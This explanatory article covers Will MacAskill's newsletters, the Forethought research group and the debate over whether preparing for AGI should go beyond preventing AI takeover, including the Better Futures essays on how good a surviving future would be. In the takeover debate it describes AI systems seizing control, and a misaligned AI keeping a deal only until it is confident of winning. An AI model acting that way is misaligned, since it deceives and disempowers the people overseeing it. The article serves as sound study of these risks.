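# Will MacAskill's Substack and his writing on better futures and ethics after AGI

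## MacAskill's Substack and its relation to Forethought

William MacAskill is a moral philosopher who helped start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do as much good as possible with people's time and money. According to his website, he was an associate professor at Oxford from 2015 to 2024, wrote *Doing Good Better* (2015) and *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and cofounded Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a small nonprofit that studies how to handle very fast progress in AI.

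MacAskill's recent writing appears in two easily confused Substack newsletters: *Both/And*, which is his own, and *ForeWord*, which belongs to Forethought and published summaries of his *Better Futures* essays in August 2025. In those essays, he argues that even if humanity survives, it will probably fall far short of the best future open to it, and that people can do something about this now. Elsewhere he argues that preparing for AGI takes more than preventing AI takeover, in which AI systems with unintended goals take control from humanity.

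AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described it as "AI that is as good as humans". More precisely, it means AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can. That work includes AI research, which is the basis for the idea of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability once AI does the research that improves AI. The number of human researchers and their working hours limit the pace of research while people do most of it, but when AI systems do it, each improvement also improves the researchers, so the next one can come sooner.

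How much sooner is disputed. MacAskill gave his best guess in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a critical post on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. He expects that fully automated AI research would produce in one year the progress that would take three to five years at the rates of the time. That is a smaller explosion than some others predict, and he put the probability of a much larger one at 10 to 20 percent.

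Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. MacAskill argued for it to a general readership in *What We Owe the Future*. On his website, he describes it as a call to do "much more to protect future generations", which mainly suggests preventing catastrophes. *Better Futures* addresses the other part of improving the long-run future, which is how good that future will be if people do prevent catastrophes.

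### Both/And

MacAskill's personal newsletter is at willmacaskill.substack.com. He opened it with a placeholder post on 10 August 2023, and the archive shows no other posts for the next two years. A copy of the archive from March 2026 lists four further posts, all from the last four months of 2025. This account does not cover any posts he has published there since March 2026.

The first real post on *Both/And*, on 18 September 2025, was a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superhuman AI would predictably kill everyone. MacAskill considered the risk serious but thought the book's arguments for near-certain doom were weak. When a critic on the EA Forum read the review as complacent, he replied in a long comment there.

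On 10 October 2025 he followed it with *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, in which he proposed that the movement adopt the mission of making the transition to a post-AGI society go well. He based it on a memo for that year's Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run effective altruist organisations, and also posted it on the EA Forum.

The remaining two posts are about giving money away. On 2 December MacAskill announced a charity match of up to £100,000 across ten charities, and on 25 December he published a Christmas message that pointed readers back to it. He also set out the rules on his EA Forum profile. He would give the money regardless of what others donated, so their donations could change only where it went. He would divide it in proportion to the public donations, but count each charity as having already received £1,000 and give no single cause area more than £40,000.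 For example, if the public had given £10,000 to one charity and nothing to the other nine, that charity would have counted as having £11,000 out of £20,000, or 55 percent, and the cap would have reduced its share from £55,000 to £40,000. The charities included GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in extreme poverty, METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Forethought, which MacAskill flagged as his own organisation.

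For the Christmas message, MacAskill gave Claude, Anthropic's AI model, some facts about himself and asked how he compared with other 38-year-old men. The answer placed him in roughly the top 1 to 3 percent worldwide. He then tried a Giving What We Can tool that shows the life a randomly chosen person might lead. The tool selected a life in India that was about nine years shorter, with thirteen years of schooling instead of his eighteen and about a tenth of his income after adjusting for local prices.

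The March 2026 copy of MacAskill's Substack contains two essays on AI and two appeals for donations. He does much more of his day-to-day arguing on the EA Forum, where his profile lists 279 comments. His long research essays are published elsewhere.

### Where *Better Futures* appeared

Forethought published *Better Futures* on forethought.org on 3 August 2025, as five main essays meant to be read in order and a supplement. It never ran as a series on *Both/And*. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) presents the project as a complement to work on near-term catastrophes such as human extinction. He asks how to improve the futures in which people survive.

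The series page names only Forethought's William MacAskill, but half of the six texts have a second author. Fin Moorhouse, a colleague at Forethought, co-wrote the second and third essays, and the economist Philip Trammell co-wrote the supplement. Crediting MacAskill alone with the claim that a near-best future is hard to reach therefore leaves out Moorhouse, who co-wrote the essay that argues for it.

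In the two weeks after publication, Forethought ran a shorter piece on *ForeWord* for each of the main essays, every time under a new title:

| Essay, 3 August 2025 | Authors | Post on *ForeWord*, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Introducing Better Futures* | MacAskill | "Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?" (4 August) |
| *No Easy Eutopia* | MacAskill and Moorhouse | "Is eutopia the default outcome post-AGI?" (6 August) |
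| *Convergence and Compromise* | MacAskill and Moorhouse | "Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?" (8 August) |
| *Persistent Path-Dependence* | MacAskill | "The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone" (11 August) |
| *How to Make the Future Better* | MacAskill | "How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)" (15 August) |
| *Supplement: The Basic Case for Better Futures* | MacAskill and Trammell | none |

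In these titles, as in the essays, "eutopia" means a near-best future. Forethought released a nearly three-hour interview with MacAskill about the series on its podcast on 4 August, under the same title as that day's post.

In April 2026, the EA Forum republished the full text of Forethought's *Better Futures*, which first appeared in August 2025, as a sequence of posts, and Moorhouse answered readers' questions in a discussion thread for a week. The forum versions also include readers' objections in the comments. The *ForeWord* posts are quicker to read but abridged, so a reader who wants to know exactly what an essay assumes needs the full text on forethought.org or the forum.

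### Forethought and its namesake

MacAskill founded Forethought with Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar. The team began work in mid-2024 and launched publicly in March 2025, when it also released a long paper, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025). The paper surveys the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, and AI takeover is one of its ten headings.

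The founders described their subject as the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability. One part of it is preparing for an intelligence explosion, which includes questions about who controls new weapons, what rights digital beings should have, and how to stop someone from using AI to set up a dictatorship. The other part is achieving what they called a near-best future, and *Better Futures* belongs to this part. They modeled Forethought on the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and on a team at the funder Open Philanthropy that had written long reports on when transformative AI might arrive. They planned to stay small and write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, without lobbying policymakers directly.

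They also said that Forethought would have no party line, so a *ForeWord* post by one of MacAskill's colleagues is poor evidence of what MacAskill thinks, even on a question close to his own. Differences within the team were already visible at the launch, when one member was asked about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence bit by bit as AI takes over their roles. This person guessed that Moorhouse and Davidson were pretty worried about it. The same person doubted that it was a good thing to work on, partly because people might see the bad versions coming and stop them.

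When Forethought launched, it had enough money to operate at its existing size until about March 2026. The money came from two wealthy donors whom Forethought did not name, and one forum reader objected to their anonymity. The founders were seeking another $1 million to $2 million, in part to depend on fewer people, and they appealed for funds on the forum again in November 2025.

Forethought has almost the same name as an older organisation, the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research, which MacAskill founded in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* entry, the foundation worked closely with the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford on longtermism, global catastrophic risk and ways of affecting the long-run future, and it shut down in 2024. The new Forethought took over some of the foundation's legal and administrative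 structure but has a new team and regards itself as a new project. Its founders apologised for the confusion and said they had considered around 500 names without finding one they liked better.

People still confuse the two organisations. The forum entry warns readers not to mix them up, but the posts listed beneath it include several from the new one, such as Davidson's April 2025 post on how a small group could use AI to seize power. References to "Forethought" from before mid-2024 are to the Foundation.

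### ForeWord in 2026

Forethought publishes a newsletter, *ForeWord*, at newsletter.forethought.org, where it promises its latest research under the question "How should we navigate explosive AI progress?" Some posts summarize a paper and link to the full version on Forethought's website. Others appear in full in the newsletter, such as James Tillman's essay of 9 November 2026 on AI models that keep improving when they get far more computing power per task than they used in training. The rest are episodes of *ForeCast*, Forethought's interview podcast.

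How much of this MacAskill writes varies by month. Of the twelve items from 4 August to 25 September 2025, he wrote or co-wrote five and was the guest in a sixth. He was prominent again in early 2026. Forethought's *Sitemap* (2026) for *ForeWord* lists 26 titles, without bylines, from January to about the beginning of April. Eight clearly match articles that Forethought credits to him, alone or with colleagues, on subjects such as AI character, moral public goods, and an international project to build AGI. Three more probably do. For example, "What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?" looks like the newsletter's title for *Viatopia*, his January essay on a state of society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes.

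By the autumn MacAskill hardly appeared on the front page. Forethought published twelve posts between 17 October and 18 November 2026, nine written pieces and three podcast episodes. MacAskill wrote none of the nine. Stefan Torges wrote three, Davidson two, and Tillman, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Avi Parrack one each; Jordan Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse wrote the other together. The subjects were more strategic than those of the 2025 essays. They included whether the United States could slow its AI research and still lead China, whether the first country to industrialise space could lock out the rest, and how military command by AI could fail at a single point. One of Torges's pieces did stay close to MacAskill's themes. It was about how long humanity would need for a "long reflection", a period in which it works out its values before taking irreversible steps.

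MacAskill appeared only once in those weeks, as a speaker on the 17 October podcast episode, Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). He and his colleague Mia Taylor discussed how donors could use their money during and after an intelligence explosion, and why the wealthy should consider handing much of their giving over to others. A single month is a small sample, and he may have been busy with work that had not yet come out. Still, someone who subscribed to *ForeWord* in late 2026 to read MacAskill would have received mostly other people's work.

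| Outlet | Address | Publisher | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Both/And* | willmacaskill.substack.com | MacAskill | Occasional personal posts: a book review, an essay on effective altruism, charity appeals |
| *ForeWord* | newsletter.forethought.org | Forethought | Summaries of papers, essays and podcast episodes by the whole team |
| Forethought's website | forethought.org | Forethought | Full papers, including all of *Better Futures* |
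| EA Forum | forum.effectivealtruism.org | Effective altruism community site | Reposts of full texts, with readers' objections and MacAskill's comments |

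## Should preparation for AGI go beyond preventing AI takeover?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that very fast progress would force many hard decisions on the world within a few years, and that some of these cannot wait for help from aligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligent AI that pursues the goals its makers intend. They wrote the paper to oppose the view, held by many people who expect superintelligent AI, that everything depends on alignment. On this view, humanity permanently loses control if alignment fails, and AI can solve the remaining problems if it succeeds.

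### A century of progress in a decade

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" opens with a thought experiment in which everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arrives in the ten years after 1925. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

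People do not think or negotiate faster when technology improves faster, and elections still come every few years, so faster technological progress would not just be the same history at a higher speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which the century's technology arrives at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

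Growth rates are the reason to expect such a decade. As of March 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these allow 25 times as many AI "researchers" each year, before counting any gain in their ability. That is growth of 2,400 percent, or 600 times the rate for human research effort, which grows about 4 percent a year. The difference hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research. But once AI contributes as much as all human researchers together, total effort starts to grow at close to the AI rate. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" considers it likely that AI will reach that point within two decades.

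Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries are made first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century's worth of progress, which is a little less than doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. (A later passage gives ten billion for what appears to be the same scenario.) They then raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and equipment that thinking cannot replace, but ten million-fold growth is still a thousand times more than that.

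The margin is so wide that the argument could hold even if the growth rates were badly wrong. It is more vulnerable to doubts about whether thinking can substitute for the rest of research. The paper replies that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could provide enough progress even if medicine did not advance. That supports the overall estimate, but a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself produce the weapons and robots the paper warns about, which need laboratories and factories. The paper's stronger reply to this problem is that thinking would be so abundant that people could use the equivalent of millions of years of it to design the most useful experiments, and later have robots run them.

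The argument does not require AI to improve itself without extra chips, a feedback loop to which MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds. The loop can keep going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the AI software. Otherwise each round of gains is smaller than the last and progress levels off.

### Has AI research sped up?

More evidence appeared in 2026 on the first step, AI speeding up research on AI itself. The 2025 paper had relied on a trend in which the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long they take human experts, doubled about every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of estimates that METR updated in 2026, that length was by then growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. The analysis also predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once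 reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Some of the acceleration may therefore come from a one-time shift in spending toward reinforcement learning.

It is harder to establish whether AI's own help accounts for the rest. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of its model, but METR thought the results showed little because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research at an earlier stage than its argument assumed.

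Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, has argued separately that coding agents more than double what Anthropic's researchers get done, though he notes that colleagues disagree. The dispute is partly about bottlenecks. Suppose researchers used to split their time equally between coding and other work, and need both in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time, they could at most double their output, by spending all their time on the other work. Much larger increases in code would then mean either that the proportion is not fixed or that much of the code is of little use. One reader suggested that faster coding lets a team test more ideas but find good ones only about as often as before.

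AI models were improving faster than before on METR's tasks, but it remained disputed how much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. This evidence also covers only AI research, while the claim about a century of progress in a decade also depends on much faster progress in robotics, biology and manufacturing.

### Problems that aligned AI would leave

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how well the present and future go depends greatly on how people handle it. AI takeover is one of these challenges, and they keep their discussion of it short only because others have written so much about it. Several others would arise even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

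Even AI that stays loyal to its operators could be dangerous if it serves a dictator. Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders or change sides. An automated army and bureaucracy would remove that check. The regime could also last much longer, because its leaders could copy the values of their AI supporters unchanged, whereas human supporters lose faith or die. New weapons would add to the risk. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.

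Digital minds pose a different problem, since nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious. Companies will have reasons to build AI companions that seem to have feelings, whether or not they do, and to train AI workers to deny having any. Political rights would be difficult to grant even if everyone agreed that some systems deserved them, because giving each AI one vote would shift power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

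AI could also damage public reasoning, either by convincing people of skilfully argued falsehoods or by making them so wary of persuasion that they ignore good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect the overall effect to be positive. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

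A sceptic can grant all this and still argue that alignment comes first, because aligned superintelligence would handle these problems better than people can now. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. They see little point in funding more manual drug discovery just before AI transforms it, and they would leave most nanotechnology work until later.

We can't leave a problem for superintelligence to solve if the problem arrives first. Human conspirators could seize a country with AI of intermediate ability, because they may already have the money, political office and allies that a rebellious AI would have to acquire. If they succeed, they will control the superintelligence that comes afterwards, so nobody else will be able to use it to undo the coup.

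Waiting also fails when an opportunity expires. Treaties take years to negotiate, and whoever holds office when the intelligence explosion begins may still hold it when the important decisions are over. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could agree now that the winner of a race to superintelligence will share power, since each would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to offer this deal. The bargain depends on extra resources mattering less the more one has. A leader who thought five times the resources were five times as good would be indifferent between the guarantee and the gamble. The two countries would also need a way to bind the winner, which the authors admit is very hard.

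These are good reasons to start some work early, but how much effort that work deserves compared with preventing takeover depends heavily on how likely takeover is.

### A global halt or many measures at once

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as close to certain on the present course. They note that training selects for an AI's behaviour, not the motives behind it. An AI trained to paint a barn red, for example, might come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, since any of these would get the barn painted. They expect a much more capable AI to find new ways to satisfy such drives, most of which would leave no place for people. They add that developers cannot rely on trial and error, because they can test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, and the danger comes when it is strong enough to do so.

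So the two authors want governments to stop the race. They write that "all over the Earth, it must become illegal" for companies to carry on as they have been. They would put advanced chips under international monitoring, perhaps starting with any collection of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024. Self-driving cars and narrow medical AI could continue.

In his review, MacAskill found the argument weaker than he had hoped. AI developers have tools that evolution, the book's main analogy, lacked, and today's models strike him as imperfectly but not catastrophically misaligned. His main complaint was that the book skips the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. People could use each generation of AI to help align or control the next, so they would not have to align a superintelligence unaided. He also thought a misaligned AI might be cautious enough to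 accept a deal instead of attempting a takeover. He called the proposed halt extremely unlikely and possibly harmful, because stopping the leading companies could let others catch up. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, shared part of his disappointment and described the authors as "persistently unable to update their priors".

Rob Bensinger, who helped develop the position the book defends at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the review to mean that governments should not intervene. He replied that gradual progress does not remove the danger. A general who receives one new soldier a day can still end up with enough for a coup, and his good behaviour beforehand shows little about what he will do then. AI that is weak enough to trust is probably too weak to solve alignment, he argued, and an AI would keep a deal only until it was confident of winning. Bensinger wrote that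 even a 90 percent chance of all MacAskill's hopes coming true would be too low, since nobody would put their family on a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misread him. He supported monitoring computing power and wanted the option to slow AI development later, and he conceded that he had worded one sentence on regulation badly. He described his position as "everything and the kitchen sink". On this view, takeover risk is high but not extremely high, somewhere between 1 and 40 percent, and many technical and political measures would each reduce it a little. He meant that range to cover a group of related views. His own estimate, which he had given to 80,000 Hours, was 1 to 10 percent.

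He also worried that the book's message that only a worldwide ban can help could lead people to neglect easier measures, give up, or accept so much central control over AI that a human dictatorship becomes more likely. He recalled a potential donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but refused to consider it because they had concluded that "AI safety" meant stopping AI.

The two sides were partly addressing different questions. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure that no other work makes a meaningful difference to the risk, while a reader asked how he could be sure that such work would be enough. Both can be right, because measures that cut the risk from 50 to 40 percent would be well worth having but would still leave an intolerable risk. Bensinger and MacAskill agreed that an option to slow down would be valuable, but they differed more sharply on the current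 pace of progress. MacAskill said he kept changing his mind but leaned towards thinking faster progress at that point was mildly good, because an intelligence explosion that began sooner would have fewer chips to draw on and would unfold more slowly.

### The "third way" and its critics

Three weeks after the review, MacAskill applied his view to his own movement in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*. Some people told him that effective altruism had done its job by drawing attention to AI and could now fade away. Others wanted it to return to global health and animal welfare. He instead proposed keeping the existing causes and adding many of the grand challenges, including AI-enabled coups, the rights of digital minds and AI's effects on public reasoning. He suggested that about 15 percent of people in the movement should work mainly on the new areas at first, and 30 percent or more later.

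His case is largely that the other problems are more neglected. Technical safety research already had training programmes, and some employers were paying starting packages of about $1 million a year, while people had almost no way to enter several of the other fields. He adds that a 20-year-old student who needed three years of preparation would begin contributing to AI safety in 2028. If AGI came soon, that might be too late to affect alignment, but many of the other problems would still be unsolved.

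High estimates of takeover risk do not automatically defeat this argument, as the philosopher Toby Ord showed in the comments. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance of takeover, and a 90 percent chance that a world which escapes it wastes most of its potential. The chance of a very good future is then 1 percent. Eliminating either danger raises it to 10 percent, but halving both raises it to about 30 percent. MacAskill replied with a less favourable case, in which takeover risk is still 90 percent but other problems destroy only half of the remaining value. Eliminating takeover risk would then raise the future's expected value from 5 to 50 percent of its potential, while halving both problems would raise it to only 41 percent. He still preferred a mixed approach, since halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

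The table compares halving one problem with halving the other, which neither example does. It does this for MacAskill's 90 percent case and for a takeover risk of 5 percent, which is within his range.

| Takeover risk | Value lost for other reasons | Expected value | After halving takeover risk | After halving other losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 47.5% | 48.75% | 71.25% |

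If the risk of AI takeover and the amount by which a surviving humanity would fall short of its potential are equally hard to halve, the larger problem should come first. Much of the disagreement over priorities therefore comes from disagreement about the size of the takeover risk, and the rest from disagreement about the size of the shortfall.

One commenter rejected the separation between the two problems, arguing that humans will lose control of the future to superintelligence whether or not it is friendly. Protecting democracy or shaping AI's character would then matter mainly as a way of getting a friendly superintelligence. Another replied that, even if so, work on coups and persuasion deserves more effort because it would help people get through the intelligence explosion. The answer depends largely on whether people will still make important decisions after superintelligence arrives,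 which MacAskill's list assumes and the first commenter doubted.

Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher, suspected that some of the new problems cannot be solved without pausing AI for decades. Protecting digital minds may require understanding consciousness, and resisting AI persuasion may require knowing what makes philosophical reasoning reliable. A movement whose members built careers around quicker answers might become overconfident in them and make a pause harder to achieve.

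MacAskill also favoured slowing down, especially a pause at human-level AI, but he thought short delays would bring most of the benefit. If the value of time grows logarithmically, stretching the intelligence explosion from six months to a year helps as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is far easier to achieve. Dai replied that this fails when several problems must all be solved, and offered a formula to illustrate. Suppose each problem has an even chance of being solved with no pause, and each decade of pause halves the chance of failure. With four such problems, the chance of solving all of them is about 6 percent without a pause, 32 percent after ten years and 59 percent after twenty. The second decade adds 27 percentage points, while going from six months to a year adds about one. This example is only illustrative and leaves out how much harder it is to secure twenty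 years than one, but it shows that MacAskill's conclusion depends on treating the problems as separable.

Others doubted that effective altruists were the right people for the work. One commenter, though sympathetic to the new causes, thought that newcomers to fields with few mentors and little feedback could easily do nothing useful or set a bad direction. Another, who already worked on some of these topics, feared that an influx of people who think mainly in terms of individuals and consequences might miss problems about culture and institutions, such as a gradual shift of power away from people in general. This commenter would not double the size of the field if all the newcomers leaned that way. MacAskill told Dai, who had similar worries, that he did not want effective altruism to be the only centre for such work, but that almost nobody else was doing it. He compared this to the early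 days of AI alignment, when nearly all the researchers came from effective altruism and the neighbouring rationalist community.

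## How good would the future be if humanity survives?

The case for working on problems besides AI takeover depends on how far humanity would fall short of its potential if it survives. MacAskill estimates this shortfall in *Better Futures* and argues that it would be large even in futures that people today would consider wonderful.

### Surviving and Flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill splits the value of the future into two quantities. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of the future's value this century, for example through extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of the best feasible future's value. If a failure to survive counts as zero, the expected value of the future is S × F.

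Fully solving survival would raise S to 1 and gain (1 − S)F. Fully solving flourishing would raise F to 1 and gain S(1 − F). MacAskill illustrates this with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own views. With these numbers, solving survival would gain 0.02 and solving flourishing would gain 0.72, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to just 0.125 would be worth as much as removing every risk to survival.

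| S | F | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

Flourishing is the larger problem whenever F, the value of the future if humanity survives as a fraction of the best achievable, is lower than S, the probability of survival. Someone who expects survivors to build a nearly ideal world, with F at 0.9, would conclude from the same model that survival is the larger problem if they put S below 0.9.

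The ratio compares the sizes of two problems, not what an extra year of work on each would achieve. Suppose a budget could cut the risk of not surviving by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent. With F at 0.1, that would raise the expected value of the future by 0.002. Spending the same budget on flourishing would do as much good if it closed about 0.3 percent of the gap between F and 1. Nobody knows how easy that would be. MacAskill considers this doubt the strongest argument against his perspective, and he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

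He also borrows a point from Trammell, his co-author on the supplement that develops the model more formally. A world that needs rescuing from extinction is more likely than average to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways, so saving it gains less than you would expect from the average F.

In *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), James Brobin called the essays one of the most important works in longtermism. But in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he objected that they contain too much speculation about a world after AGI that nobody can describe with confidence. This is a serious objection to any particular value of F, but a less serious one to the ranking of the two problems, because with S at 0.8, flourishing is the larger problem for any F below 0.8. If F were 0.5, though, flourishing would be only 4 times larger, and it could easily lose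 that advantage if it is harder to work on.

A forum reader raised a similar worry with Moorhouse in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, saying that Forethought seemed to have a very specific vision of the future. Moorhouse replied that Forethought's assumptions are worth working on if they are reasonably likely, and that he was not extremely confident in any one of them. He did worry that unstated assumptions shared by his colleagues could influence their research without being scrutinised.

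### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that only a small range of futures would achieve most of the value possible. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They value other futures by comparing them with gambles between extinction and the best feasible future. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin flip between them.

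This makes their claim strong. Saying that a wonderful future is worth less than 0.5 means that the coin flip would be better, which they admit is not intuitively obvious. Moorhouse added in the discussion thread that a low score should not make a future sound barren, since its joy and freedom would be real and it could still be far better than the world today.

MacAskill and Moorhouse first argue that serious moral failures are normal and often hard to recognize for the people living among them. Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishment, and many, including some of the victims, did not see these as wrong. People with very different values think that serious moral failures continue today. An opponent of abortion might point to the more than 70 million abortions a year, a cosmopolitan to children dying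 of easily preventable diseases, and a socialist to extreme inequality. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the suffering of farmed animals may offset most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

To test whether wealth and technology would fix such failures, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with hardly any war or suffering, and ask what could still be wrong with it. It might be billions of times smaller than it could have been. Its people might own digital minds that deserve rights, or give those minds the vote and lose control to them. They might fill the world with blissful beings who have no knowledge or friendships, which would be close to ideal if only experience matters but a disaster if knowledge and friendship matter too. Many of these choices have no option that is good on every reasonable moral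 view.

One flaw can remove most of the future's value if that value is the product of several factors instead of their sum. Suppose there are five factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. If every factor scores 0.9, the product is 0.59. If one of them falls to 0.1, the average is still 0.74 but the product drops to 0.07. MacAskill and Moorhouse also let all five scores vary at random. The expected value is then about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 percent of the others is worth 0.48, and one better than three quarters of them is worth 0.034, or 7 percent as much.

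The model illustrates the claim but can't show that F is low, because its authors chose both the number of factors and their independence. A society that reasons well might get many things right at once. If the five scores always rose and fell together, the expected value would be about 17 percent of the best feasible future rather than 6.5 percent. Brobin points out that hundreds of factors would instead make the expected value so small that work on flourishing would probably take priority even if it were extremely difficult.

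He also calls it a major mistake that the factors cannot go below zero. Humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat digital minds on a vast scale, which would make the future worse than extinction. If F were negative, raising S would do harm. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse answered that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely or unimportant. MacAskill's draft estimate is that bads such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as comparable goods. He suspects that missed opportunities are a bigger problem than the creation of bads, but he is far from certain.

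### Which theories of value make the target narrow?

In its most technical part, *No Easy Eutopia* tries to find a plausible theory on which a mostly-great future, worth at least 0.5, is easy to reach. It begins with theories on which value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to resources, as in total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing. People could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on these theories a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. If the best uses of matter and energy produce far more value than typical ones, a mostly-great future would also require putting most of the resources in all those galaxies to something very close to the best use.

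If value has an upper limit, a modest civilisation might get close to it. But if the limit applies to the universe as a whole, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Over such a small range, value increases almost linearly even if it eventually levels off, so the conclusions are nearly the same as those of total utilitarianism.

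Suppose instead that the limit applies only to humanity's own contribution, and that a common-sense utopia around one star reaches half of that limit. The result then depends on how the theory combines goods and bads. If it scores them separately, with equal limits, one star system's worth of bads subtracts half of the maximum. A civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars would then fall short of mostly great if just one part in 10²² went wrong.

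If the theory subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, a wide range of futures counts as mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this version implausible. If a future contained millions of galaxies of horrors and just enough good elsewhere to balance them, adding one happy solar system would move it from being as bad as extinction to being mostly great.

This search works well against anyone confident in one of these theories, but it is less decisive for people who are unsure. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with equal credence in three theories. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, which is unlimited. A plain average gives 0.53, which makes common-sense utopia mostly great. They reject this method because it ties a theory's influence to the size of the universe. When astronomers learned in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion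 times larger than they had thought, the method would have required cutting the weight of unlimited theories to less than a billionth of what it had been. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer methods that give unlimited theories more influence, which makes the target narrow again. But they also show that the choice of method can reverse the ranking of a safe option and a risky, ambitious one, and they draw no firm conclusion about which method is right.

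MacAskill has since proposed his own theory in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He worries that on most existing theories the ideal future is endless copies of whichever mind produces wellbeing most efficiently. He pictures all possible kinds of experience as a colour wheel that lives light up. The first experiences of a kind brighten their region a lot and later copies add less and less, so total value has a limit and variety is good in itself. In a toy version with nine regions worth at most 1 each, copies of a single life can never be worth more than 6, while a varied world can approach 9. MacAskill thinks that approaching the limit in the full theory would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, so the theory changes which future is ideal but hardly makes it easier to reach. In Forethought's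 newsletter summary he called the theory "probably the best idea I've ever had". He says its main weakness is that additional suffering of the same kind also counts less and less. Where enough similar suffering already exists, it could be better to add any amount more, together with one barely good life, than to do nothing. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter gave the example of infinitely many people going from bliss to torment so that one person can eat an M&M. MacAskill argues in the draft that any theory with a lower limit on value has similar consequences if people maximise expected value. Without such a limit, a minuscule chance of enough suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia.

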